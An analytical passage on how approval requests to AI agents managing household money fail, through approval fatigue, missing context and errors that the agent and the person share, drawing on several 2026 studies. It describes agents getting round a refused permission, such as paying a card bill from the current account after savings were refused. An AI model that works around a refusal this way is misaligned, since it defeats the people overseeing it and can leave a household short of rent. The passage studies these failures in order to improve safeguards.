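An approval request should bring a person's attention back to their money if they read it. Most of the recent evidence comes from people who use agents to write software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

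These reports describe failures, so they can't show how often people approve a harmful action. They do suggest that the wording of a request matters as well as the number of requests.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing what their agents did because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by information. More detail didn't always help. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit instead of growing trust, which weakens the case for giving an agent more freedom after a long run of approvals.

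Agents often look for another way to do a task after someone refuses permission. If a household says no to using its savings to pay a card bill, an agent might pay from the current account instead and leave too little for rent. The agent should treat a refusal as applying to the payment itself as well as the account, at least until it has asked why the household refused.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names approval fatigue as a core weakness, but it also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This approach may work well for a coding task that takes an hour, but it offers much less protection against an error in a card repayment, which is over in one step.

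Even careful readers sometimes can't judge a request because it leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem that agents add to the old one of people ignoring permission screens. Suppose an agent asks three times, a week apart, to move $500 from the "car" savings to the card. The first transfer leaves $1,000. The second leaves $500, which sounds like a reasonable reserve but is $120 short of the premium. Each request should therefore show the total already moved and the bills still to come.

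*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving each action with setting standing rules and with automated review, among people who don't work in software. The rules cover everyday consequences, including spending. The study looks at agents that go beyond what the user asked for. A household that tells its agent to pay off the credit card, forgetting that the insurance premium is due, would have a different problem, because the agent would be following instructions.

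None of these studies measures how often people approve a harmful transfer between their own accounts, so it is unclear whether that rate is below the 38% at which asking stopped being worthwhile in the card example.

### When the agent and the person miss the same thing

Using both safeguards helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose an agent misses half of all earmarks, and people wrongly approve a quarter of the transfers that would break one. If the two errors are unrelated, 12.5% of earmarks get past both checks:

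0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%

If the person overlooks only earmarks that the agent has also missed, the figure is 25%, so twice as many earmarks go uncaught. Some overlap is likely. For example, a household's first annual premium isn't in its past records, and the household isn't yet used to paying it. An agent that misses the premium will also leave it out of its request, which makes the household less likely to remember it.

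Researchers could measure this by testing agents and people together, using real requests written by the agent and bills that participants actually have to pay. They would also need to follow up with the participants, because a household that cancels a trip after finding the money gone may leave no record of the loss. Hello Digit's mistakes, by contrast, produced overdraft fees that a regulator could count.
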